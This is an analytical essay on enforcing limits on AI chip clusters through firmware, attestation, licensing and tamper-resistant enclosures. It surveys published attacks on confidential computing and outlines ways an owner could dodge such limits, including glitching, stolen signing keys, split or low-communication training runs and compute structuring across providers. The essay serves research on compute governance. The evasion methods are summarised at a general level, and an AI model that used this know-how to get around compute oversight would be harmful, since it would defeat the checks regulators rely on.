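Suppose an attack costs $20 million to develop. If it exploits a firmware flaw, repeating it costs almost nothing, so unlocking 100,000 chips costs little more than unlocking one. If it is a physical attack, each attempt might cost $10,000 and work 80% of the time on chips worth $30,000. Including the chips lost in failed attempts, each unlocked chip then adds $20,000, for a total of $220 million for 10,000 chips and about $2 billion for 100,000. Unlocking 10,000 chips would take 12,500 attempts, or 34 years for a laboratory that handled one a day. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* therefore prioritizes stopping cheap attacks that work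 on thousands of chips.

High costs may still not deter everyone. A project with a billion dollars to spend on 10,000 chips could spend $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price assumed here. The shortage of equipment and the risk of discovery may deter such a project more than the expense does.

Some violations also require breaking very few chips. Under a fixed set, the company could link separate pods by breaking two chips, and it might pay $1 million for each. To get around a licensing scheme, it would have to break every chip it wanted to use. A cluster limit of this kind therefore needs much stronger physical protection than a license.

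### Secure boot and rollback protection

Secure boot checks who signed the firmware but doesn't check it for mistakes. If the manufacturer signs a version with a security flaw, attackers can exploit it on every chip that still accepts that version. The manufacturer can release a corrected version that advances the rollback counter, but an owner who wants to exploit the flaw has no reason to install it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that chips include the counter's value in their attestation, so a regulator can check whether a chip still accepts the old version. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each license specify a minimum firmware version. A chip with older firmware would then stop working when its current license ran out.

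An attacker with physical access may be able to make the signature check wrongly succeed by disturbing the chip's voltage or using a laser. This is called fault injection, or glitching. Chips can defend against it by repeating important checks, varying their timing and including circuits that detect the disturbance. These defenses make each attempt less likely to succeed, which lowers *p* in the formula.

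Stealing the manufacturer's signing key would be worse, because secure boot would accept the thief's firmware as genuine on every chip that trusts the key. A dishonest employee could do the same by getting the manufacturer to sign modified firmware.

AMD's server processors also guard against old firmware by deriving the key that signs attestation reports from a secret hardware seed and the firmware version, so that old firmware cannot sign reports as a newer version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from one generation of these processors, EPYC Milan, using only software, which allowed them to forge reports for any firmware version. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability behind the first stage of the attack and issued a security brief. If chips subject to a limit had such a flaw, a report of up-to-date firmware would no longer be evidence that a chip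 was running it.

### Meters and counters

Users can reset the performance counters on today's AI chips, so O'Gara and colleagues describe a secure meter that resets only under specified conditions, such as when a license is renewed. The connection between the meter and the part of the chip that signs the report also needs protection, because an attacker could otherwise change the reading in transit.

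Redundant meters make readings harder to fake, because an attacker has to falsify all of them consistently. Petrie and Aarne suggest checking other measurements against power use. For example, if a chip reports that it is idle while drawing 1,200 watts, either the chip is faulty or someone has falsified its report. However, an owner can alter a power reading taken outside the sealed enclosure more easily than one taken inside.

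Counters also have to keep their values when the power is cut. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping a fast-changing count in ordinary memory and copying it to flash about once an hour. A capacitor, which stores a small amount of electricity, would power one last copy if the supply failed. Without a capacitor, the chip could round the count up each time it started, so the owner would gain nothing by switching it off.

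A log of clusters changes much less often than a count of operations, so the chip could record each new cluster in protected memory before exchanging any data. A power cut would then not erase the entry.

### Keys for each chip

If all chips shared one signing key, an attacker who extracted it from a single chip could forge reports for all of them. If each chip has a unique key, an attacker who steals one can forge only that chip's reports, and the manufacturer can remove the key from the registry if it learns of the theft. To conceal 200 chips in a full account, the company would have to steal about 200 keys. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each chip generate its own key, so that the factory never holds a copy.

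They also suggest storing the key in a small cryptographic module, separate from the circuits that run the owner's programs. This leaves fewer places for a flaw, but an attacker may still be able to work out the key from the chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. Engineers counter these side-channel attacks with circuits designed to reveal as little as possible about the key. These circuits take up space, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that Petrie's compact security blocks leave enough room for them. His main version avoids part of the problem by storing no secret key.

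The keys that sign licenses need even better protection, since anyone who stole one could license every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

A genuine signature can also come from the wrong machine. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. The research found that an attacker could redirect an attestation-based connection to a compromised machine even though the client had checked a legitimate one. None of the seven methods the researchers tested for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this. The flaw received a high severity rating and affected systems including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. A regulator would face a similar problem if a chip in one building could supply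 the attestation for a chip in another.

### Breaks of confidential computing

The closest existing technology is confidential computing, which uses trusted execution environments to protect a cloud customer's data from the cloud provider. In Nvidia's version, a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD server processor controls the GPU. As *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains, the GPU's protection inherits the security assumptions of that processor. Several research teams have shown how fragile those assumptions are:

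- WireTap and Battering RAM, from autumn 2025, used physical access to attack the protected environments on older Intel servers, and Intel said such attacks were out of scope.
- TEE.fail, from October 2025, extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines and used them to compromise Nvidia's GPU protection, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, while Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that physical attacks of this type were out of scope.
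- StackWarp, from January 2026, let a malicious host run its own code inside protected virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026); AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and released patches.
- Fabricked, from April 2026, read protected memory and forged attestation reports on AMD processors using only software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*; AMD acknowledged the flaw and listed firmware updates.
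- XCA's *Mior* (2026), from September, describes another software-only attack that can forge AMD attestation reports.
- DDRop, also from September 2026, took full control of protected virtual machines on Intel processors and had a more limited effect on AMD's, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*; both companies said that attacks requiring physical access were outside their threat models.

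Manufacturers can often fix software-only flaws with an update if rollback protection works. Physical attacks are harder to fix. The DDRop paper says that a simple software patch is not feasible.

Intel and AMD's position makes sense for cloud computing. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that its security model assumes whoever houses the machine won't attack it physically. Under a cluster limit, the company with the 1,200 chips houses the machine and may have a strong motive to attack it. AMD has begun to address this weakness by checking for one type of memory manipulation each time the machine starts and reporting the result in the attestation.

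The equipment for these attacks is also cheap. The device for TEE.fail costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek, and the one for DDRop less than $200. An attacker would still have to open the servers, so locks, seals and cameras could help even if the electronics cannot resist the attack. These results are a strong reason not to rely on today's confidential computing for protection against a chip's owner. They apply less to a sealed guarantee processor, which would not have to depend on a server processor.

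### Tamper-evident seals

Petrie and Aarne suggest making tampering evident by adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but opening a large share of the chips in a data center without detection would be much harder than opening one. They estimate that adapting existing methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years.

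Inspections are more likely to catch tampering when the owner has to open more chips. Suppose the company has tampered with 200 of its 1,200 chips, and inspectors examine 25 at random. If the seals always reveal tampering, the inspectors have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of those chips. But if the company has tampered with only two, to link a pair of pods, the chance is about 4%, and inspectors would have to examine around 820 chips to raise it to 90%.

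The company could also claim that the altered chips were lost or broken. Inspectors would therefore need to account for missing chips and require owners to hand over broken ones.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) can compute a chip's key by measuring tiny manufacturing differences in the chip's enclosure, such as the electrical properties of a wire mesh in its wall. Cutting through the wall changes the measurements, even if the power is off at the time, so the chip can no longer reproduce its key or sign reports.

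Losing the key does not by itself stop the chip from computing. Designers could use the key to encrypt firmware that the chip needs, but an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could run it on many chips. A PUF may also take seconds to generate its key, while active sensors can respond to an attack within milliseconds.

### Enclosures that destroy the chip

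A tamper-responsive enclosure contains always-on sensors that can monitor the electrical properties of a mesh, or send radio waves through the enclosure and detect changes in the reflections. Other sensors can watch for lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden changes in temperature. Petrie and Aarne propose letting many sensors trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker could not disable them all from a single point.

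Such enclosures already protect small cryptographic devices. In April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines were certified at the highest level of FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model.

In the flexHEG design, Petrie and colleagues would have the enclosure erase the chip's secrets when it detects tampering, including the key for signing reports. For guarantees about future use, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne consider three methods:

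- Capacitors charge during normal operation and, when triggered, send a damaging voltage through important parts of the chip. Manufacturers could add them without redesigning the main chip.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A chip could contain thousands or millions of them and work only while they are in the right pattern. They would have to be part of the chip's design from the start.
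- Nanothermite is a material that burns very quickly and at high temperature. A thin layer on the chip would destroy the circuits beneath it when a small electrical pulse set it off. This is the most experimental of the three.

All three need electricity during an attack, as do the sensors. The enclosure therefore needs a battery that lasts through shipping, storage and power cuts, or an attacker could unplug the chip and open it without setting off the response. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a small battery inside the enclosure and a larger one outside. If someone removed the outer battery, the inner one would leave enough time for maintenance before triggering the response. The system would also have to respond before the last battery ran flat, so an owner who left spare chips in a warehouse too long could lose them.

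False alarms would be expensive. If one enclosure in 10,000 triggered by mistake each year, a company with 100,000 chips would lose 10 of them.

Repairs are another problem because a secure enclosure should ideally stay sealed. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A larger enclosure is easier to design but more likely to contain a broken part. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with 72 chips would have a 97% chance of at least one failure. Manufacturers could include spare chips if the network could route data around the broken ones.

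### Cooling a sealed chip

Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, far more than the smart cards and small controllers for which engineers developed many anti-tamper methods. One option is to place the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, but the layer then has to conduct heat extremely well. The temperature difference across it is

Δ*T* = *Pd* / (*kA*)

where *P* is the heat in watts, *d* the layer's thickness, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Suppose the heat passes through 16 square centimeters of ordinary plastic, a tenth of a millimeter thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per meter per degree. The difference would be 375 °C, and the chip would overheat at once. With copper it would be about 0.2 °C, but a mesh of sensing wires needs some insulation between them.

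The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure, but then the heat must escape through the wall. Air cooling needs openings, and an attacker could insert tools through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, but it might be safer to seal one loop of liquid inside and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

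Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that states probably can. They do not know the cost of defeating them on each additional chip, which is the figure that matters most for a state with 100,000 chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it economically implausible for even a state to modify thousands of chips individually, and treats hidden functions added during manufacturing as the greater concern. It therefore recommends tamper evidence as the standard, as in nuclear inspections. This is reasonable for a treaty whose members want to avoid getting caught, but it would not restrain a state that had decided to leave.

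O'Gara and colleagues note that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper, but the circuits are getting smaller and harder to alter. Replacing chips every few years could force attackers to start again, but only if each new generation fixes the old flaws. The older chips would remain vulnerable for as long as their owners kept them.

### AI and the search for flaws

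AI is making it cheaper to attack software. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. For a chip limit, AI would reduce the one-time cost *F* of software attacks, which are already the cheapest to repeat.

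Manufacturers can use the same models to look for flaws before they sign a new version. AI can also help them with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. O'Gara and colleagues think that verifying every part of a system is probably infeasible, but that verifying the parts most important to security may be worthwhile. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia appears to have already formally verified the security logic on some of its GPUs' small processors.

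The main obstacle to formal verification has been labor. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Firmware that counts chips and checks signatures could be small enough to benefit from the same approach.

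A proof about firmware usually assumes that the hardware works correctly, and a glitching attack breaks that assumption. The proof also covers only the stated property. For example, firmware could provably refuse to connect a chip to more than 999 others and still allow 100,000 chips to train together in a ring.

AI will probably help defenders most with small, newly written firmware, such as the code for a guarantee processor. Attackers have better prospects against the large amount of older code on chips already in use, especially the first instructions a chip runs at start-up, which no update can replace. AI should change physical attacks less, since even a team with very good models would have to open and modify the chips one at a time.

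## What a count of connected chips misses and what it wrongly flags

Even if nobody could tamper with the firmware, the number of connected chips might be the wrong thing to measure. Regulators care about chips because of the models that can be trained on them, and a chip count is only an indirect guide to that. A developer could train a powerful model without crossing the limit by using fewer chips for longer, and a company could cross it while doing harmless work.

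### A count is not an amount of computation

The size of a training run depends on three quantities:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

A cluster limit restricts how many chips a developer can connect, but not how long the chips run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 100,000 chips need 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 chips need 289 days and 1,000 chips need about eight years. To choose a limit that would catch a run of this size, the regulator has to guess how long a developer will wait. A developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days and about 8,000 to finish in a year.

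A limit of 1,000 chips would therefore make a run of 10²⁶ operations impractically slow, but it would be less effective against smaller runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A thousand chips could reach that threshold in 289 days.

A cluster below the limit can still train a large model. In August 2026, Marin, an open academic project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives December 1 as the planned end of the main training phase. The run uses 792 Nvidia chips in 11 racks of 72, and the plan was for about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations over roughly three months, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article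 *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). At that pace, these chips would pass the EU's threshold in about 11 months.

The speed of each chip also matters. Marin's figures imply about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, close to the rate assumed above for the older H100. But the figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* for the same type of rack imply about 1.6 × 10¹⁵, nearly four times as many. At that rate, 1,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in two years instead of eight. A limit on the number of chips therefore becomes looser as chips get faster and training software improves. The flexHEG interim report's limit on a cluster's total computing speed would account for faster chips but not for better training software.

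### Training over slow links

Cluster limits also assume that chips need fast links to combine their updates to the model after every training step. In low-communication methods, each group of chips instead trains its own copy of the model separately for many steps. The groups then average their changes and continue from a common version.

This greatly weakens any limit based on fast links. In the earlier example of two pods with a link of 1 gigabyte per second, exchanging corrections after every step made training 15 times slower. If the pods exchanged changes only once every 100 steps, training would take 14% longer than with instant communication. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo, a method from 2023, worked with up to 500 steps between exchanges, with only a small loss in performance. Developers can also compress the changes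 or send them while the next steps are running.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest runs of this kind, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The sites computed for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed changes, so they were computing about 94.5% of the time. The timing assumes download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second. One fixed-set proposal would allow 1 gigabyte per second between pods, which is 16 times as fast, so its limit would not have slowed the run.

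Each site uploaded its changes to cloud storage, and the others downloaded them from there, so the sites never connected to each other directly. Firmware that recorded each chip's direct partners would have shown about 20 small, seemingly unrelated groups.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, but it did worse on some other tests. This is weak evidence about how much the method reduces quality, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models used different training data. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) provides a better comparison. Its models with up to 9 billion weights, trained in eight separate groups, performed about as well as models trained in the usual way, with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. *The Hitchhiker's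 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 12 billion weights trained in four regions of the United States.

| Run | Weights | Sites or groups | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | About 18% of time spent on exchanges |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 | About 5.5% of time spent on exchanges |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, main tests (2026) | Up to 9 billion | 8 | Little or no loss on benchmarks |
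| Decoupled DiLoCo, four regions (2026) | 12 billion | 4 | Little or no loss on benchmarks |

0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, over ordinary 1-gigabit connections in July 2025.

All these runs are small by frontier standards. Judging by its size and training data, Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations to train, a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest completed internet-based runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models. The computation used in internet-based runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather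 enough chips. It expects bandwidth to be less of an obstacle.

A company that already owns the chips does not have that problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) therefore distinguishes distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several distant sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes computing power and nobody is in charge. A cluster limit mainly has to address distributed training, which large developers are already moving toward because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place.

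For such a company, the main drawback of splitting a run is less efficient training. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single cluster. By the same extrapolation, 10,000 chips in ten pods of 1,000 would need about 450 days to match a 10²⁶-operation run that takes a single cluster 289 days. With 100,000 chips in 100 pods, the time would rise from 29 days to about 71. These figures are rough, and the Google team's results suggest that the loss may be smaller. But by these figures, a limit of 1,000 connected chips would slow a developer with 100,000 chips by only a factor of two or three, whereas a developer with only 1,000 chips would need eight years for the same run.

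A company can also lay its own fiber to keep the links between distant sites fast. Epoch AI modeled a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites along a 4,800-kilometer network. The run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. A limit applied separately to each building would miss a run like the one Epoch AI modeled, but a limit covering all fast links would catch it, because the modeled network carries 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites.

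The rule has to define "connected". Counting only chips with fast links misses groups that exchange data rarely, while counting every chip that can pass data to another by any route would cover most chips on the internet.

### Adding a meter or a license

The most direct remedy is to measure computation as well as connections. Low-communication training changes how chips work together but, as Kryś and colleagues point out, does not reduce the computation needed. O'Gara and colleagues expect better decentralized training to weaken cluster limits and checks on what chips are computing the most, and licensing and location checks less.

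With Petrie's example license, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 450,000 licenses whether the chips formed one cluster or a hundred. Splitting the run would, if anything, require more licenses, because split training is less efficient.

However, a meter alone cannot distinguish one large training run from many small jobs. A company that uses 10²⁶ operations in a year might have trained one frontier model or answered many customers' questions. A count of connected chips helps to tell these apart if the developer uses fast links. With both measurements in place, a developer who wanted to hide a large run would have to accept slower training and explain where its licensed operations went. That explanation could be checked using the compute accounting described earlier.

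A developer might also rent chips from several cloud providers and keep each part of the run below the reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. They think monitoring data volumes and internet addresses might reveal it, but that this would be hard unless the providers share information. If a single authority issued licenses that named the customer as well as the chip, it could add up each customer's use across all providers.

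Another response is to monitor smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller buildings to find them. With 1,000 chips per site, there would be 100 buildings, each harder to distinguish from an ordinary data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents the strongest version of this concern, that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

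Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more optimistic in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*. They think nobody is ever likely to train the most powerful models of the day on large numbers of home computers, so regulators can concentrate on data centers. They also expect that flexHEG devices could detect and prevent distributed training on other flexHEG devices. But to do this, the devices would have to examine the workload, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

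### Correct alerts about harmless work

Companies use large clusters to serve chatbots, run scientific simulations and train models that pose no particular danger. A chip count cannot distinguish these uses from a dangerous training run, so an alert can correctly report a large cluster and still be useless.

A regulator would have little reason to investigate Marin's training run, for example. The project publishes its code, data recipes and training logs during the run, so the regulator could learn far more from its website than from the chips. Yet three more racks would bring the run from 792 chips to 1,008 and trigger an alert.

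The number of such alerts depends heavily on the limit. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 15.7 million H100s. That is enough for at most 15,700 clusters of 1,000 H100s, or 157 clusters of 100,000. The real numbers would be lower, since many chips are in smaller groups and some clusters are much larger. But a low limit could easily produce more alerts than a small agency could investigate, and a high limit would let many more dangerous runs happen without an alert.

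Suppose that 500 clusters exceed the limit and ten of them are training models that worry the regulator. Even if the firmware never makes a mistake, 98% of the alerts will be about the other 490 clusters. Investigators who find nothing that often may start to treat alerts as routine. If the chips slow down or stop automatically, the harm is greater, because the owners of those 490 clusters lose computing power for no benefit.

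Some owners could avoid being wrongly flagged by dividing their chips. A chatbot service can run on many independent groups of chips, so a company with 1,200 could declare two groups of 600 and lose little beyond some ability to move chips quickly between jobs. A simulation that needs all 1,200 at once could not be divided this way. The regulator could grant exemptions in advance, but would then need a way to check that an exempt cluster was not being used for training.

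To be more useful, an alert would have to include more information about the work. O'Gara and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that chips might provide. Each would help rule out some harmless cases but would also reduce privacy.

| Added to the alert | What it helps to rule out | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of computation | Short jobs and brief tests | The size of the project, or only which side of a limit it is on |
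| Type of work | Chatbot services and simulations | When a company starts or stops training |
| Details of the model or data | Training that poses little danger | Facts about the product itself, even if auditors never see the weights |

The amount of computation is the easiest measure to add without exposing much. The chips could total their operations since the cluster formed and report only whether the total had passed a threshold such as 10²⁵. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 1,200 chips would take eight months to reach it, so the regulator could ignore shorter jobs.

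Identifying the type of work is harder. Frontier training tends to use many chips, run them steadily near full capacity and produce regular patterns of communication. A program could look for these signs, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner could disguise them by adding irrelevant work. They also note that dividing the work among several data centers or providers would make the total hard to estimate.

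Even a full description of the work might not settle whether it is dangerous. Aarne and Petrie point out that a model searching for security flaws does the same calculations for someone defending a system as for someone attacking it. The regulator would need to know who is using the results and why, and that information isn't on the chip.

A reasonable compromise would be to limit the first alert to the owner's identity and two verdicts, one on the number of chips and one on the amount of computation. The regulator could then ask for more if it had a reason to. Most owners would reveal little, but those with large, legitimate projects would face repeated requests for the details they most want to protect.

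### Falling costs and the shift to inference

A limit that works when it is introduced may not work for long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different rate. If the computation needed to train a model with a particular ability fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years, even if chips got no faster.

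*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, argues more generally that once somebody has demonstrated a frontier ability, reproducing it tends to become cheaper, so more people find it worth acquiring. Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the rules. Measures that raise the cost, such as export controls, delay this for a limited time, which governments should use to protect whatever else an attacker would need to cause harm. Sytsma suggests that governments can extend the delay with enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of people to monitor rises. Automated chip reports might qualify, since checking one more report costs little, but investigating alerts would not.

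Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements also help developers with more chips. Those developers will stay ahead and can use their better models to defend against weaker ones. On this view, regulators only have to govern the most capable models at any given time. The argument is convincing for risks that depend on having the most capable model. It is weaker for a model that could help make a biological weapon, because the danger remains after better models appear, and those models may not provide a defense in time.

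The growing use of inference is a separate problem. According to Ansari, a model's abilities increasingly depend on what happens after training, as developers let models reason for longer or make many attempts, build agents that give models tools and memory, and compress models to run on consumer hardware. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts. A cluster of 1,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days.

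Inference also needs fewer connections, because separate groups of chips can process separate queries. A company could therefore run a million copies of a dangerous model on small clusters that each comply with the limit.

Reinforcement learning is a form of training that consists mostly of inference. A model generates attempts at many problems, which is the inference step, then a program scores the attempts and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. In INTELLECT-2, a run with more than 800 sites or machines, generating attempts used four times as much computing power as adjusting the weights. Participants generating attempts could use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they did not have to wait for each update. As reinforcement learning accounts for more of the computation that makes models more capable, a count of closely connected chips covers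 less of that computation.

Ansari notes that monitoring individual inference queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run. A regulator could instead limit the total number of operations each owner runs, but this would restrict popular chatbots along with dangerous projects.

### Chips outside the rule

The firmware can count only the chips that run it. Older chips may lack the necessary security features, chips for gaming computers would probably be exempt, and some manufacturers may refuse to take part. Low-communication training makes these gaps more serious, because different kinds of chips can train a model together without forming one tightly connected cluster. The Google team trained a model on two types of its own AI chips at once, with the slowest groups 18% behind the fastest, and the model was as good as one from a run in which the groups waited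 for each other. Google wanted to use older hardware and keep training when chips fail, so companies that aren't trying to avoid detection also have good reasons to adopt such methods.

For older data-center chips, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. They think it could cover a large share of these chips because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of them. Owners could then send some chips back to have flexHEG features added, while inspectors would check that the rest were not being gathered into large clusters. The threshold for registration could be low, since a registry costs little to keep and would make it easier to add stricter rules later. Aarne and Petrie accept that a census could not prove that a government has no secret data center.

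Manufacturers that refuse to take part are harder to deal with. A country that can make its own chips could leave out the firmware, and no mechanism on other countries' chips would prevent this. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect governments to keep renegotiating which chips and clusters the rules cover.

Consumer GPUs are a different case because so many people own them. Nvidia's best gaming chips are not dramatically slower at AI work than its data-center chips and may offer better value for money. Aarne and Petrie would nevertheless exempt them, for several reasons:

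- Large companies already avoid them for legal and practical reasons.
- There are probably too few for anyone to build a huge cluster, and a buyer who acquired a large share of them would attract attention.
- Governments could not realistically recall the ones that people already own, so restricting new ones would achieve little.

If stockpiling became a concern, regulators could ask distributors to show that a random sample of their chips had gone to ordinary consumers. Another option is a small tax on features such as high-speed networking, which gamers do not need.

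The exemption looks somewhat riskier since June 2026, when the company Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion weights on thousands of GPUs of different kinds, including gaming chips, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). That model is still small, and Aarne and Petrie's argument was about the most powerful ones. Gaming chips are more likely to matter for adapting or running models that others have trained, and a limit on cluster size would do little to restrict either.

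With all these changes, any fixed number would need regular revision. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body follow the technology and adjust the limits on clusters of chips without flexHEG features. The body would tighten the limits if oversight failed or small clusters proved more dangerous than expected, and relax them if the risks turned out to be lower. Aarne and Petrie see US export controls as evidence that imperfect technical definitions can still be useful. After the government revised its definition of advanced AI chips in October 2023, sellers could no longer get around the rules legally, and smuggling became widespread instead.

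Revising a cluster limit would be harder, because there are good reasons both to lower it and to raise it. As training becomes cheaper and chips become faster, smaller clusters can produce dangerous models. Meanwhile, ordinary businesses are using more chips, so even the existing limit would produce more and more alerts about harmless work.

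## Who controls the keys and why others might trust the firmware

Whoever revises a limit must be able to change the firmware on chips that other people own. That power may worry owners more than the count itself. A zero-knowledge proof that a company has at most 1,000 connected chips reveals nothing else, but the firmware that produces the proof could do much more. Some of the small processors on an Nvidia GPU reportedly have access to everything on the chip. New firmware for them could copy a model's weights, lower the limit to 100 or exempt a favored competitor, and secure boot would accept it as long as the signature was valid.

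The two most important keys are the update key and, in designs that have one, the license key. The holder of the update key signs firmware and so decides what the chips measure, report and obey. The holder of the license key can stop chips by not signing licenses. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the manufacturer typically approves firmware, and a government may be able to order a manufacturer under its authority to sign something. Owners can often decline to install new firmware today, but they would lose that choice if licenses required a recent version.

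### The dispute over kill switches

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip intended for the Chinese market (Fortune, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. The regulator justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

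In the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia makes a general case against kill switches, built-in controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's main objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, whereas engineers normally protect a system with several layers so that no one flaw can shut it down. Nvidia argues that a kill switch wired into the chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers or hostile states would try to exploit. Governments and companies rushed to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, and Nvidia sees no sense in creating a new flaw on purpose.

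Nvidia also warns that kill switches would destroy trust in American technology. Its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as data centers. The company does not object to optional software under the user's control, such as the feature that lets people erase a lost phone.

Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key so that law enforcement could decrypt the messages, an arrangement called key escrow. Two federal agencies each held half of every key, which did little to reassure people who distrusted the government as a whole. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data law enforcement needed for access and still use the encryption. The government eventually abandoned the program.

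Nvidia's argument is strongest against licensing, since a thief with the license key could unlock chips and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key could stop the chips from working. But Nvidia's customers already depend on a single point of failure, its firmware-signing key. Anyone who stole that key could install malicious firmware on chips that trust it. The medical scanners are also a weak example, because a limit on large clusters would not have to cover them, and Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement features only on specialized AI chips.

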